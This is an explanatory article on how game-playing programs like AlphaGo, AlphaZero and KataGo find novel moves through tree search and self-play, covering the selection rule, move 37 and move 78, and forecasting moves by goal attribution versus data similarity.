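# Novel strategies in game-playing AI: search, self-play, and when a system's goal is needed to predict its moves

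## The players, their parts, and two ways to predict a move

For decades, researchers have tested artificial intelligence on the two-player board games chess and Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go professionals, by four games to one. Commentators found a few of its moves highly surprising, and some called them beautiful and creative, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026). The best known is move 37 of the second game. A later DeepMind program, AlphaZero, started with only the rules and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours of training.

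Game-playing programs can find strong moves that no human record would have suggested. How they do this is partly a question of engineering and partly one of prediction. To predict a program's next move, someone can work out which move best serves the result it plays for, or look at what players did in similar positions. The two methods sometimes give different answers.

### Two games too large to search

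In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A stone never moves once placed, so its influence can last to the end of the game. Chess has an 8 by 8 board and six kinds of piece, and the aim is to trap the opponent's king. Plaat calls chess more tactical, because one capture can overturn a position at once, and Go more strategic, because a move's effects often lie further ahead than any program can search.

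In chess and Go, both players can see everything, and one side's win is the other's loss. Every position therefore has a correct result under perfect play. A computer could in principle find it by following every line of play to its end, but there are far too many lines. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game for chess, and about 250 and 150 for Go. That is roughly 10^123 possible sequences in chess and 10^360 in Go. Checkers, with about 10^18 positions, was just small enough for researchers to solve, and perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. Plaat puts the number of positions at 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* estimates that complete tables of perfect chess play for just eight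 pieces would take more than 700 terabytes, and a game begins with 32. Chess remains unsolved, though the vast majority of games between top engines end in draws, according to the Hindustan Times' *Black is OK. White has a problem*.

Every player, human or machine, has to stop looking ahead at some point and judge the position. Klein (2022), in *Neural Networks for Chess*, treats chess programming as a combination of these two tasks, search and evaluation.

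### One position, and the parts of a player

A small position shows how the jobs fit together. White has a king on c2 and a pawn on c7, and Black has a king on a1 and a rook on d4. (Letters name the columns from White's left, and numbers name the rows from White's side.) It is White's turn, and the pawn can move to the last row, where White must exchange it for a queen, rook, bishop or knight.

Players nearly always promote to a queen, the strongest piece, but here that lets Black force a draw. Black gives check with the rook on c4, and White must capture it with the queen or lose the queen. After the capture, Black has no legal move but is not in check, which is stalemate. If White promotes to a rook instead, capturing on c4 leaves the black king free to move to a2, so there is no stalemate and White wins by force. Fernando Saavedra, a priest in Glasgow and a weak amateur player, found the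 promotion to a rook in 1895.

A program's objective is the quantity used to score its choices. AlphaZero's objective is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). It gives no extra reward for having a queen or winning quickly.

A policy is a function that gives each legal move a probability. In these programs it is a neural network. White's seven legal moves in the example are the four promotions and three king moves, which at best postpone the decision. A policy trained on human games might give the queen 95% and the rook 1% (invented but plausible figures). When a search follows, the policy's probability for a move is called the move's prior. A value is an estimate of the expected result from a position. A good value function would rate the position near 0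 after the queen promotion and near +1 after the rook promotion. A crude one that only counted pieces would rate the queen promotion higher.

Tree search means trying sequences of future moves before choosing one. AlphaGo and AlphaZero use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which runs many simulations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves with a high average value so far, a high prior and a low visit count (the number of times the search has already tried the move). When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, it estimates the position's value and includes that value in the averages of the moves that led there. AlphaGo then plays the most visited move. In the example, the early simulations choose the queen, reach the check on c4, and lower the queen's average towards 0. The rook's low prior delays its first visits but does not change the values they return.

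Self-play supplies the training data. AlphaZero began with random network settings and played both sides of each game, choosing moves by search. Training then pushed the value output towards the actual game results and the policy output towards the moves the search chose. If the search kept choosing a rook promotion, the policy would eventually give that move a high probability too.

Playing strength is usually given in Elo, a rating scale on which only the differences between ratings are meaningful. A player rated D points higher than an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), or 79% for a lead of 230 points and 91% for 400. Ratings earned against separate pools of opponents cannot be compared. For example, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network that earned a rating of 2895 against humans on the website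 Lichess and 2299 against other programs there.

### Three kinds of player

A game-playing program can use search during training, during play, during both, or not at all. AlphaGo and AlphaZero combine neural networks with tree search, which they run during every game. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero, does the same.

A distilled network plays without searching, but it was trained on the output of a search. Ruoss and colleagues took 10 million human games and used Stockfish 16, a leading search-based chess engine, to estimate the moving player's chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They then trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict these estimates, about 15 billion in all. During a game, the network scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score, without trying out sequences of moves. AlphaZero's policy network,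 when used without search, is also a distilled network because it was trained to match the output of a search.

An agent with search-free training has not used tree search at any stage. DeepMind built one while developing AlphaGo. It started as a copy of a network trained to predict human experts' moves, then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, training made the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's moves less probable. Silver and colleagues describe this second stage as training the network to win games rather than to predict moves accurately. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one it had started from, and 85% against Pachi, a Go program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. It is an impure case because it learned some of its good play by copying humans.

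During a game, a distilled network and a search-free agent choose moves in the same way. Both are policy-only agents, which take the move straight from the network's output. They differ in where their strategies can have come from. An odd but strong move by a distilled network may be one that a search discovered months earlier, but this can't explain such a move by a search-free agent, which never had a search to learn from.

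### Novel compared with what

A move is novel if it has a low probability under a stated reference. The three references that matter for these programs are human games, the games the program trained on, and the program's own prior.

The rook promotion is novel relative to human games. *The Perils of missing sub-promotion*, a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, quotes a breakdown from a database of 3.2 million games. Among games with a promotion, 96.9% had a queen, 1.8% a knight, 1.1% a rook and 0.2% a bishop. But if a program has trained by self-play until 90% of its games that reach this position continue with the rook, the move is routine relative to those games, and the program's prior for it will be high too. Earlier in training, before the search had found the move often enough for the policy to learn it, the move would have been novel under all three references.

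The AlphaZero paper makes this kind of comparison for openings. Silver and colleagues took the twelve most popular human openings, each with more than 100,000 games in an online database, and plotted how often AlphaZero played them in self-play during training. The program discovered all twelve on its own and played them frequently. Much of what self-play produces is ordinary by human standards. Anyone using self-play games as a reference also needs to give the stage of training they come from, because an opening's share of games can change as training continues.

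A move can be rare without being good. *underpromotion statistics*, a post on the Chess.com forum, covers one month of games between opponents rated above 2000. In 23,948 of them, a player promoted a pawn to something other than a queen. Stockfish rated only 1,081 of these as justified; most of the others were played for show.

Simple counting also fails after the opening, because positions seldom repeat. Only 14.7% of the positions in Ruoss and colleagues' test games also appeared in their largest training set, and those came mostly from the first moves. For later positions, a model has to estimate the probability of a move "in human games" by generalising from similar positions. According to the survey of earlier work in *Matilda* (2026), the most accurate such model in chess is Maia-3, and a network from the KataGo project that imitates human players has the same role in Go.

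### Two forecasters and a fair score

Maia-3 is an example of data-similarity prediction, which forecasts behaviour from what was done in similar situations in the training data. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained it on fast games from Lichess and tested it on 884,049 positions from other games, where its first choice matched the human's move 57.1% of the time. They also trained the same network design on the search results of engine self-play, and it then predicted the engine's preferences. Someone using this method to predict AlphaZero would therefore do much worse with only human games than with AlphaZero's own, so any comparison should state which data the forecaster had.

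To predict a move by goal attribution, a forecaster assumes that the system picks moves that best serve some goal, works out which moves those are, and gives them most of the probability. The second step takes the most work, because knowing that a system plays to win doesn't help the forecaster predict its move without knowing which moves win. There are formal definitions of goal-directedness, but a forecaster can use the method without choosing one.

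For a fair comparison, both forecasters must assign probabilities to the same moves in the same positions before seeing what the program played. The percentage of correct first choices is a poor measure because it ignores confidence. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026), a study of human-like chess networks, also reports expected accuracy, the average probability given to the move played. This is better, but it rewards exaggeration. If a player moves the queen 60% of the time and the rook 40%, a forecaster who reports exactly those probabilities scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while one who gives the queen move 100% scores 0.60.

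Scoring forecasters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the move played removes that incentive. A perfect score is zero, and spreading probability evenly over 35 legal moves scores −3.56. On the same player, the honest forecaster averages −0.67, one who reports 90% and 10% averages −0.98, and the one who declared the queen certain scores minus infinity the first time the player chooses the rook. Developers already train systems with this measure. For example, AlphaGo's first network learned by raising the log-probability it gave to the human expert's move.

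Suppose a strong program promotes three pawns. In two ordinary positions, where a queen or a rook would win equally well, it chooses a queen. In the third, Saavedra's position, it chooses a rook. The data-similarity forecaster uses the human percentages from the TalkChess thread for all three promotions. The goal-attribution forecaster uses only the program's objective, which is to win. In each ordinary position, it assigns 49.5% each to queen and rook and 0.5% each to bishop and knight. In Saavedra's position, it assigns 98.5% to the rook and 0.5% to each of the other three pieces.

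| Move played | Data similarity: probability | Log score | Goal attribution: probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen, ordinary position | 0.969 | −0.03 | 0.495 | −0.70 |
| Queen, ordinary position | 0.969 | −0.03 | 0.495 | −0.70 |
| Rook, Saavedra's position | 0.011 | −4.51 | 0.985 | −0.02 |
| Total | | −4.57 | | −1.42 |

Goal attribution scores better overall on these three moves, entirely because of the last one. The data-similarity forecaster takes a large loss exactly when a move is novel relative to its data, since both mean that it gave the move a low probability. But the result depends heavily on how many such moves the sample holds. The data-similarity forecaster would already come out ahead with seven ordinary promotions for every exception, and in the Chess.com count, only about one in 1,900 games with a promotion included a justified promotion to a lesser piece.

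A forecaster can also combine the two methods by multiplying their probabilities for each move and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This gives the queen about 99% in the ordinary positions and the rook about 69% in Saavedra's. The total is −0.40, better than either method alone, because the human record separates moves that the objective rates equally, and the objective lowers the queen's probability where a queen only draws.

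## How tree search finds a move its own network thinks unlikely

AlphaGo's search uses the same two kinds of information as the forecaster who multiplied the human percentages by the objective's. One network estimates how likely a strong human is to play each move, and another estimates who will win. A move that humans almost never play therefore starts with a very low prior, and the search has to simulate it before a good result can outweigh that prior. In the 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo found one such move and missed another.

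### The four trained parts

The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 had four trained parts. Silver and colleagues first trained a 13-layer policy network to predict the moves of strong players on KGS, an online Go server, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games. On positions kept out of training, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best result from any other group.

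A larger version of the network, which also averaged its output over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, predicted slightly more moves correctly than the standard network and won 69% of its games against it when both played without search. But it took 55 milliseconds per position instead of 5, so a search that used it could examine far fewer positions. With the larger network in its search, AlphaGo won only 5% of its games against the standard version.

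The next part is a fast policy that uses only small patterns of stones around the previous move and the candidate move. It matched the human's choice just 24.2% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network. At that speed, a program can play from a position to the end of the game and see who wins. Go programmers call this a playout or rollout. One playout is weak evidence of a position's value, but the average of many gives a rough estimate.

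The third part is the self-play policy, the search-free agent that started as a copy of the human-trained network. It produced training data for the fourth part, the value network, but AlphaGo did not use the policy itself during play.

Silver and colleagues first trained a value network on the human games, but it memorised the games instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share the same result. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each. In every game, the human-trained policy played up to a randomly chosen point, the program made one legal move at random, and the self-play policy played both sides to the end. The network learned to predict the result from the position just after the random move. Its errors on training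 and test data were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

As a side effect, the random move adds positions to the training data that follow moves no trained policy would choose, so the value network is trained to evaluate what comes after an unusual move.

### One simulation from start to finish

Each simulation starts from the position on the board. At every step it follows the move whose average value plus exploration bonus is highest, until it reaches a position at the edge of the tree.

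At the edge of the search tree, AlphaGo evaluates the position twice, once with the value network and once with a playout by the fast policy. It includes the mean of the two estimates in the average for each move on the path, scored from the point of view of the player who made that move. Once a move at the edge has about 40 visits, the position after it joins the tree. AlphaGo then runs the human-trained policy once on this position to get the priors for the moves that could follow.

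After searching, AlphaGo plays the move it visited most rather than the one with the highest average value, because a high average can come from a few lucky simulations. If these are different moves, it searches for longer. It also keeps searching while the opponent thinks. After the opponent replies, it keeps the part of the tree below that reply and discards the rest.

### What each part adds

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each version had five seconds per move on the same machine. In versions without the policy network, a simpler pattern-based policy supplied the priors.

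| Policy network | Value network | Playouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| no | yes | yes | 2077 |
| no | yes | no | 1655 |
| yes (no search) | no | no | 1517 |
| no | no | yes | 1457 |

Crazy Stone, the strongest rival program, had a rating of 1929 on this scale. A search with playouts alone was about as strong as the policy network without any search, and both were well below Crazy Stone. A search that combined the policy network with playouts reached 2416. The search was also stronger with both the value network and playouts than with either alone. Silver and colleagues suggest that the value network approximates the results of games between strong but slow players, while playouts give exact results for games between weak but fast ones.

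Removing the policy network lowers the program's rating by 813 points, more than removing either of the other two parts. A search that spread its simulations evenly over all legal moves would be ineffective, so the program uses the human record to choose which few to examine first. But the policy network also makes unusual moves hard to find. Running more simulations helps too. With two seconds per move, going from one search thread to 40 raised the full program's rating from 2203 to 2890.

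The human-trained policy guided the search better than the self-play policy, even though the self-play policy is a much stronger player. Silver and colleagues presume this is because humans choose among a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning optimises for the single best move. A policy that puts nearly all its probability on one move plays well when that move is right, but if the move is wrong, a search guided by the policy will rarely try the others. For training the value network, however, games played by the self-play policy gave better results than games played by the human-trained one.

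In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues list several differences between the AlphaGo that faced Lee Sedol and the version that had beaten Fan Hui five months earlier. The later program had larger networks, trained for longer, and ran on 48 of Google's own neural-network chips, which let it evaluate positions faster. The most interesting change is that its value network learned from fast games that the whole of AlphaGo, including search, played against itself, whereas the earlier one learned from games played by the policy alone. The team repeated this step several times, each time using a program that contained the previous value network. In a later tournament, the Lee Sedol version was rated 3,739 and the Fan Hui version 3,144. The list includes no new source for the priors, so in Seoul the priors presumably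 still came from a network that imitated humans.

### The selection rule

At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average value so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the move's prior, n is its visit count, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from the same position. The constant c sets the weight of exploration, and was 5 in the version that played Fan Hui. Everything after the plus sign is the exploration bonus. It grows as the search tries other moves, because N rises while n stays the same, and shrinks with each visit to the move itself.

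Suppose the best move found so far has an average of 0.2, which corresponds to a 60% chance of winning. Another move has a prior of 1 in 10,000 and no visits. An untried move starts with an average of 0, the value of an even game. If the rival's own bonus is ignored, the search first tries the unlikely move when

5 × 0.0001 × √N > 0.2

This happens once √N passes 400, after about 160,000 simulations. Including the rival's bonus raises that figure only slightly, to about 170,000 if the rival has a prior of 50% and has received nearly all the visits.

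With a prior of 25%, the unlikely move's bonus would be 1.25 × √N, which exceeds 0.2 after a single simulation. Even if a rival move with a 50% prior gets its own bonus, the search tries the unlikely move on its third simulation. The number of simulations before the search tries a move grows with the inverse square of the move's prior, so a prior ten times lower means a hundred times as many simulations.

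| Prior | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 1% | 16 |
| 0.1% | 1,600 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 |
| 0.001% | 16,000,000 |

AlphaGo had time for 160,000 simulations. One processor thread ran about 1,000 playouts per second from an empty board, so 40 threads needed at least four seconds, and each player in Seoul had two hours. But N counts only visits to the position where the choice arises. A position several moves down the tree may receive a few thousand simulations, so a move there with a prior of 1 in 10,000 can easily go untried.

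Much of what follows depends on the result of the first try. If it returns 0.5, the move now has the highest average, and the search keeps choosing it for as long as that average stays high. AlphaGo still won't play it at once, because it plays the move with the most visits, and the rival move already has 160,000. The new move needs about as many to overtake it. If the first try returns −0.1, perhaps because one playout went badly, the move has a low average and its bonus has also halved, since n is now 1. The search then doesn't try it again until 1.44 million simulations have run.

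The starting value of 0 stands for an even game, so it also affects the two sides differently. If a player is ahead, an even game is worse than the current position, and the search doesn't try a new move until that move's bonus has grown. If the player is behind, an even game is better, so the search quickly visits every move once, and a low prior delays only the second visit. These figures illustrate the rule and do not reconstruct any search from the match. AlphaGo also rescaled the policy's probabilities with a temperature of 0.67 before using them as priors.

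DeepMind's engineers wrote this rule by hand, adapting earlier work on how to divide trials between uncertain options. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, later worked out what it approximates. Treat each move's share of the visits as a probability, and call the whole set of shares y. As the search proceeds, the shares move towards the y that maximises

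(average of Q under y) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is larger when y puts more probability on moves with high values. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and it is zero when y equals the prior. So the search behaves as if it were maximising value minus a penalty for differing from the prior. The weight of the penalty is λ = c√N / (A + N), where A is the number of legal moves, and for large N it shrinks roughly as 1/√N.

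With c = 5 and 250 legal moves, λ is about 0.11 after 1,600 simulations and 0.012 after 160,000. Take again a move with a prior of 1 in 10,000, and suppose its value is known to be 0.5 while the only serious alternative has a value of 0.2. The best y gives the unlikely move 64% of the probability at 1,600 simulations and 96% at 160,000, so a known value of 0.5 overcomes the penalty fairly quickly. But after 1,600 simulations the real search has not yet tried the move, so its value is still unknown.

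Grill and colleagues point out that the search needs many simulations to visit some moves even once, and that after it finds a good move, it needs many more before the visit counts reflect this. Their modified AlphaZero replaces the counts with the exact solution that the counts approximate. It outperformed the original on Atari games and continuous-control tasks, and visit counts did worst when the search had few simulations.

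### Move 37

AlphaGo played Black in the second game, on 10 March 2016. After 36 moves, Black held a loose line of stones along the lower side and a position in the upper right corner. Lee had just extended down the right side with a stone on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to it, on the fifth line.

Go players call this a shoulder hit. It presses the opponent's stone towards the edge, and the attacker gains strength towards the centre in exchange. Players normally aim it at a stone on the third line. Against a stone on the fourth line, it lets the opponent build territory along that line, which professionals considered too much to give away.

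Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it because he assumed someone had relayed the move wrongly. He later called the move creative and unique. Fan Hui found it odd at first, then beautiful, and said he had never seen a human play it. Lee took about 15 minutes to answer. He pushed along above the black stone, AlphaGo extended towards the centre, Lee jumped ahead, and AlphaGo turned to another part of the board. Another professional, An Younggil, admired Lee's reply as much as AlphaGo's shoulder hit.

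The shoulder hit also gave a purpose to earlier stones. *AlphaGo Don't Care* (Kierulf, 2016), written on the day of the game, pointed to move 15, a threat to cut that professionals usually save for much later. AlphaGo added a supporting stone at move 29, and the shoulder hit then made the whole formation work. Black ended up with about 10 points of territory there.

Google put the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". This figure doesn't measure how good the move is or how much AlphaGo's search favoured it. For a middle-game move, it must come from a model of human play rather than a count, most likely the policy network that also supplied the priors. That network learned mainly from strong online players, so professionals with two hours on the clock might play differently. Its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, but that is little evidence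 that its smallest probabilities are accurate. To check those, someone would have to collect tens of thousands of moves that it rates at 1 in 10,000 and see whether humans play about one in every 10,000 of them.

During the match, how surprising a move was did not reliably show how good it was. Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had more access to the program than any commentator. Yet he wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016) that an early move in the fifth game looked like a mistake but might have been a creative and effective new idea.

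AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) re-examines move 37 using KataGo, a stronger, open-source program that learned Go through self-play. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

KataGo's main developer has described the move less enthusiastically. A recent KataGo network gives it a probability of about 25% before any search. The program's evaluation of the game hardly changes over that move and the next few, so the move did not decide the game. Lee's answer was fine, and both players had other moves that were about as good. The developer thinks later discoveries by Go programs have changed human play much more.

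The network trained on human games assigns the move a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, while the self-trained network assigns it 1 in 4. Under the selection rule, a search using the human-trained prior might need 160,000 simulations to try the move, but a search using the self-trained prior tries it almost immediately. The move is routine for the self-trained network, though still novel relative to the human games of 2016.

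### Search or learned judgement

Because a human was thought unlikely to play Move 37, some writers credit the search with finding it, and others credit the value network. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (January 2017) argues for the value network. The move needed a very high average value to overcome its low prior probability, and that average came half from playouts and half from the value network. The fast policy used in the playouts had learned only from human games, so the essay concludes that the high value must have come from the value network, which had learned from self-play. It adds that a second AlphaGo, trained from scratch, might never have met such moves in self-play and so might not have learned to value them.

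Two steps in this argument are too strong. After enough simulations, the bonus leads the search to try any move, and the move then needs only a somewhat better average than its rivals. The fast policy can also score a move well even if it would be unlikely to choose that move. It plays on from the position after the shoulder hit, and if Black's stones there are well placed, Black will win more of the playouts, even if the moves in them are ordinary.

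The conclusion is still plausible, because the position requires little calculation. KataGo's main developer describes the continuations as obvious, with no critical tactics to resolve. It is hard to judge whether the resulting shapes will favour Black over the next 50 to 100 moves. No search can follow the game that far, so the judgement has to come from evaluations of the positions where the search stops. The developer thinks nobody would find the move by brute force alone.

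But AlphaGo also needed search to choose the move. On its own, the policy network would have chosen something else in nearly every game, because it gave the move such a low probability (if Google's figure is indeed its output). The search tried the move, and the evaluations then kept it in favour. Search and evaluation are not fully separate, though. The value network in the version that played Lee Sedol had learned from games that AlphaGo played with search, so some of its judgement came from earlier searches.

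AlphaGo's own figures for the shoulder hit would show how much learned judgement and look-ahead each contributed to the choice better than any later program's figures can. If the value network already preferred the position directly after the move, the choice came mostly from learned judgement. If the move's average value overtook those of its rivals only after the tree had grown deep beneath it, look-ahead contributed more. KataGo's 25% prior cannot settle this, because KataGo learned from different games, but it does show that a trained network can propose the move without searching.

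### Move 78

In the fourth game, on 13 March, a move with the same estimated probability worked against AlphaGo. The program again played Black and held a strong position for the first half of the game, with a large sphere of influence in the centre. At move 78, Lee put a white stone directly between two black ones, a move called a wedge. The professional Gu Li called it divine and admitted he had not foreseen it. In American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol Notches Win Against AlphaGo in DeepMind Challenge Game 4* (2016), Redmond called it "really brilliant" and said it enabled Lee to win.

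AlphaGo responded badly at move 79, while estimating its chance of winning at about 70%. The estimate did not fall sharply until move 87. The program then played a string of poor moves and resigned after move 180.

Google also gave the wedge a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played. AlphaGo's search uses the same human-trained priors and the same selection rule for both players' moves. If Black has a 70% chance of winning, the position's value is 0.4 for Black and −0.4 for White. If untried moves start at 0, which is better than −0.4, the search tries the wedge early. But the wedge's strength depends on accurate follow-up moves, which a single evaluation is unlikely to reveal. Suppose that evaluation returns −0.6. The wedge then looks 0.2 worse than White's best alternative, and its exploration bonus is 5 × 0.0001 × √N / 2, where N is the number of visits to the position where White can play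 it. The search will not return to the wedge until N reaches 640,000.

When Lee played the wedge, AlphaGo kept only the part of its tree below that move. That part would have been nearly empty, because AlphaGo had mostly searched replies that Lee did not choose. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, similarly attributed the collapse at the time to a known weakness of Monte Carlo tree search, which can neglect the one line of play that matters.

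AlphaGo's search had neglected the wedge, which explains why the move came as a surprise but does not fully explain AlphaGo's reply at move 79. Once the wedge was on the board, AlphaGo could spend its whole search on the answer. Black could have answered well by threatening to capture the wedge stone from below, a move some commentators found during the game. AlphaGo played one point to the left instead, so its priors or its values must also have been wrong in the sequences after the wedge.

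A later experiment by an amateur supports the same conclusion. He gave the position before move 78 to Leela Zero, an open-source program built on the AlphaGo Zero design, and let it run about five million simulations. It never explored the wedge. When he played the wedge himself, Leela Zero made the same reply as AlphaGo, even after a million simulations. He then let the program play both sides from move 83, and Black won. The wedge was therefore probably not a winning move against correct play, though it was a very good move against a program that had hardly searched it and would answer it wrongly.

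Silver and colleagues note that Monte Carlo tree search converges on perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, because the exploration bonus eventually brings the search back to every move. With limited computation, a low prior is much more dangerous on an opponent's move than on the program's own. If AlphaGo had never tried move 37, it could have played one of several alternatives of about the same quality. But its opponent's move 78 required an exact answer, and AlphaGo had barely searched for one.

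In June 2016 Aja Huang, a member of the AlphaGo team, told an audience in the Netherlands that DeepMind had fixed the weakness and that the program now kept Black's advantage after move 78. But KataGo's main developer still considers long, exact tactical sequences the weakest point of modern Go programs, and says that human professionals occasionally calculate them better.

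## How self-play turns search results into new openings

KataGo gives move 37 a 25% prior because its training feeds the results of earlier searches back into the network. DeepMind introduced this kind of loop in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, and AlphaZero extended it to chess and shogi. A move that takes a long search to find in one round starts the next round with a higher prior. After enough rounds, the network proposes the move without any search.

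### One round of the loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs, a policy and a value, and it uses no playouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network supplies the prior probabilities for the next moves and an estimate of the game's result. Like AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero starts with only the rules.

In each round, as Silver and colleagues describe it, the best version so far plays 25,000 games against itself, with 1,600 simulations for every move. It stores each position together with the share of visits each move received and, once the game is over, the result. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, so that the games differ from one another. After that it plays the most visited move. Training then takes batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network to reduce

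(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

Here z is the result for the player to move, +1 or −1, and v is the network's value. π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the policy's probability for that move. The last term penalises large network parameters θ, with k = 0.0001, to limit memorising.

The middle term is the negative of the logarithmic score used to grade forecasts, so training scores the policy as a forecast of the search's visits. If the policy gives two moves probabilities of 0.4% and 99.6%, and the search gives them 38% and 62% of its visits, the term is 2.10. It reaches its minimum, 0.66, when the policy gives exactly 38% and 62%.

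After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network plays 400 games against the current best one and replaces it in self-play if it wins more than 55%. AlphaZero drops this test and always plays with the latest network (Silver et al.). It also halves the number of simulations per move to 800. Its chess training took nine hours and 44 million games.

The policy learns something new only where the search result differs from its own prediction. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a simple example in which the network assigns a high probability to a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply and shifts its visits to a safer move. Braun trained a small chess program with the same loop on one eight-GPU machine in two and a half days. Most of the training samples were drawn with a preference for positions where the search had changed the move probabilities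 a lot. Braun also tried to save computation by searching many positions only briefly. The visit counts in those positions stayed close to the network's prior, and the program was roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. Braun tentatively suggests that the network learns little from targets that are easy to predict.

### How an unlikely move becomes the first choice

Without some extra randomness, the loop could simply confirm its own habits. A move with a tiny prior would get no visits, the stored visit share would be zero, and training would lower the prior further. AlphaGo Zero therefore adds noise to the priors at the root, the position actually on the board:

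P = 0.75 · p + 0.25 · η

The noise η gives each legal move a random share, and the shares add up to 1. The program draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, whose setting controls how uneven they are. At AlphaGo Zero's setting of 0.03, with 250 legal moves, only two or three moves typically get a tenth of the noise or more, and these moves change with each draw. AlphaZero uses 0.3 for chess, which has far fewer legal moves. The noise only leads the search to try a move, and the search abandons the move if it then does badly.

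In an example with invented numbers, a Go opening position comes up repeatedly in self-play, and the usual move there has a value of 0.1. A second move has a prior of only 0.1% because the value output for the positions that follow it used to be too low. Training has now corrected that output to 0.3. The example uses the selection rule with an exploration constant of 1.5.

Without noise, the search would need about 6,300 simulations before it tried the second move, but it runs only 1,600. With noise, about one search in thirteen tries the move, and usually then gives it most of the visits. Averaged over all searches, the move gets about 5% of visits.

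The policy moves toward 5% gradually, because each round's games make up only a twentieth of the 500,000 in use. If the policy matches the average visit share over all those games, the prior rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. With a prior above roughly 0.3%, every search tries the move before its simulations run out, whatever the noise.

| Round | Prior before the search | Average share of visits |
|---|---|---|
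| 1 | 0.1% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 38% |
| 3 | 2% | 86% |
| 4 | 7% | 87% |
| 8 | 24% | 89% |
| 14 | 51% | 93% |
| 21 | 85% | 98% |

The search ranks the new move first from round 3 onward, but the network on its own doesn't rank it first until round 14. By then the program has played another 325,000 games, about 7% of the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's first training run.

In real training, the noise also makes the search visit bad moves, and a new network doesn't always pass its test. The values change too, because the same network plays the other side and learns to answer the move. If it finds a good answer, the move's value falls, the search visits it less, and its prior shrinks again.

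### Corner sequences found and dropped

Go players know many joseki, standard corner sequences that give both sides a fair result. The AlphaGo Zero paper tracks several of them through the three-day training run. Five joseki common in professional play appeared in self-play without any human examples.

AlphaGo Zero's preferred corner sequences changed as it trained. After 10 hours, its most frequent sequence began with a weak move. After 47 hours, it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in which a player enters the opponent's corner at the point on the third line from each edge. Professionals play that sequence too, but AlphaGo Zero later found and preferred a variation that was not in the record of human games.

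AlphaGo Zero also discovered Go concepts in a different order from humans. Beginners learn early about ladders, chases in which one player repeatedly threatens capture in a zigzag across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in training.

Silver and colleagues also compared the finished network's play with human play. They trained a second network of the same design on human games and tested both on professional ones. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions. The self-trained network, which had trained without any human games, matched it in 49.0%, and a larger self-trained network reached 51.3% after 40 days of training. The self-trained network predicted the winners of the professional games better than the human-trained one, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Within 24 hours of training, the self-trained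 player was beating the human-trained one.

### Chess openings over a million steps and five centuries

AlphaZero rediscovered the twelve most popular human chess openings and beat Stockfish in matches that started from each of them. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied how this rediscovery happens. They trained AlphaZero several times, each for a million steps from a different random starting point, and recorded the network's prior during training.

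For the first 25,000 steps, the prior over opening moves stayed nearly flat. Then, within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of its training, the network adopted the most common human first move, the king's pawn to e4. The queen's pawn to d4 rose at about the same time. Black's four most common replies to e4 went from 20% of the prior to 80% between steps 25,000 and 60,000. The network also had false starts. For example, when both sides had advanced the king's pawn two squares, it quickly came to favour a queen's pawn move as White's second, then dropped it almost as quickly for the knight move that humans prefer.

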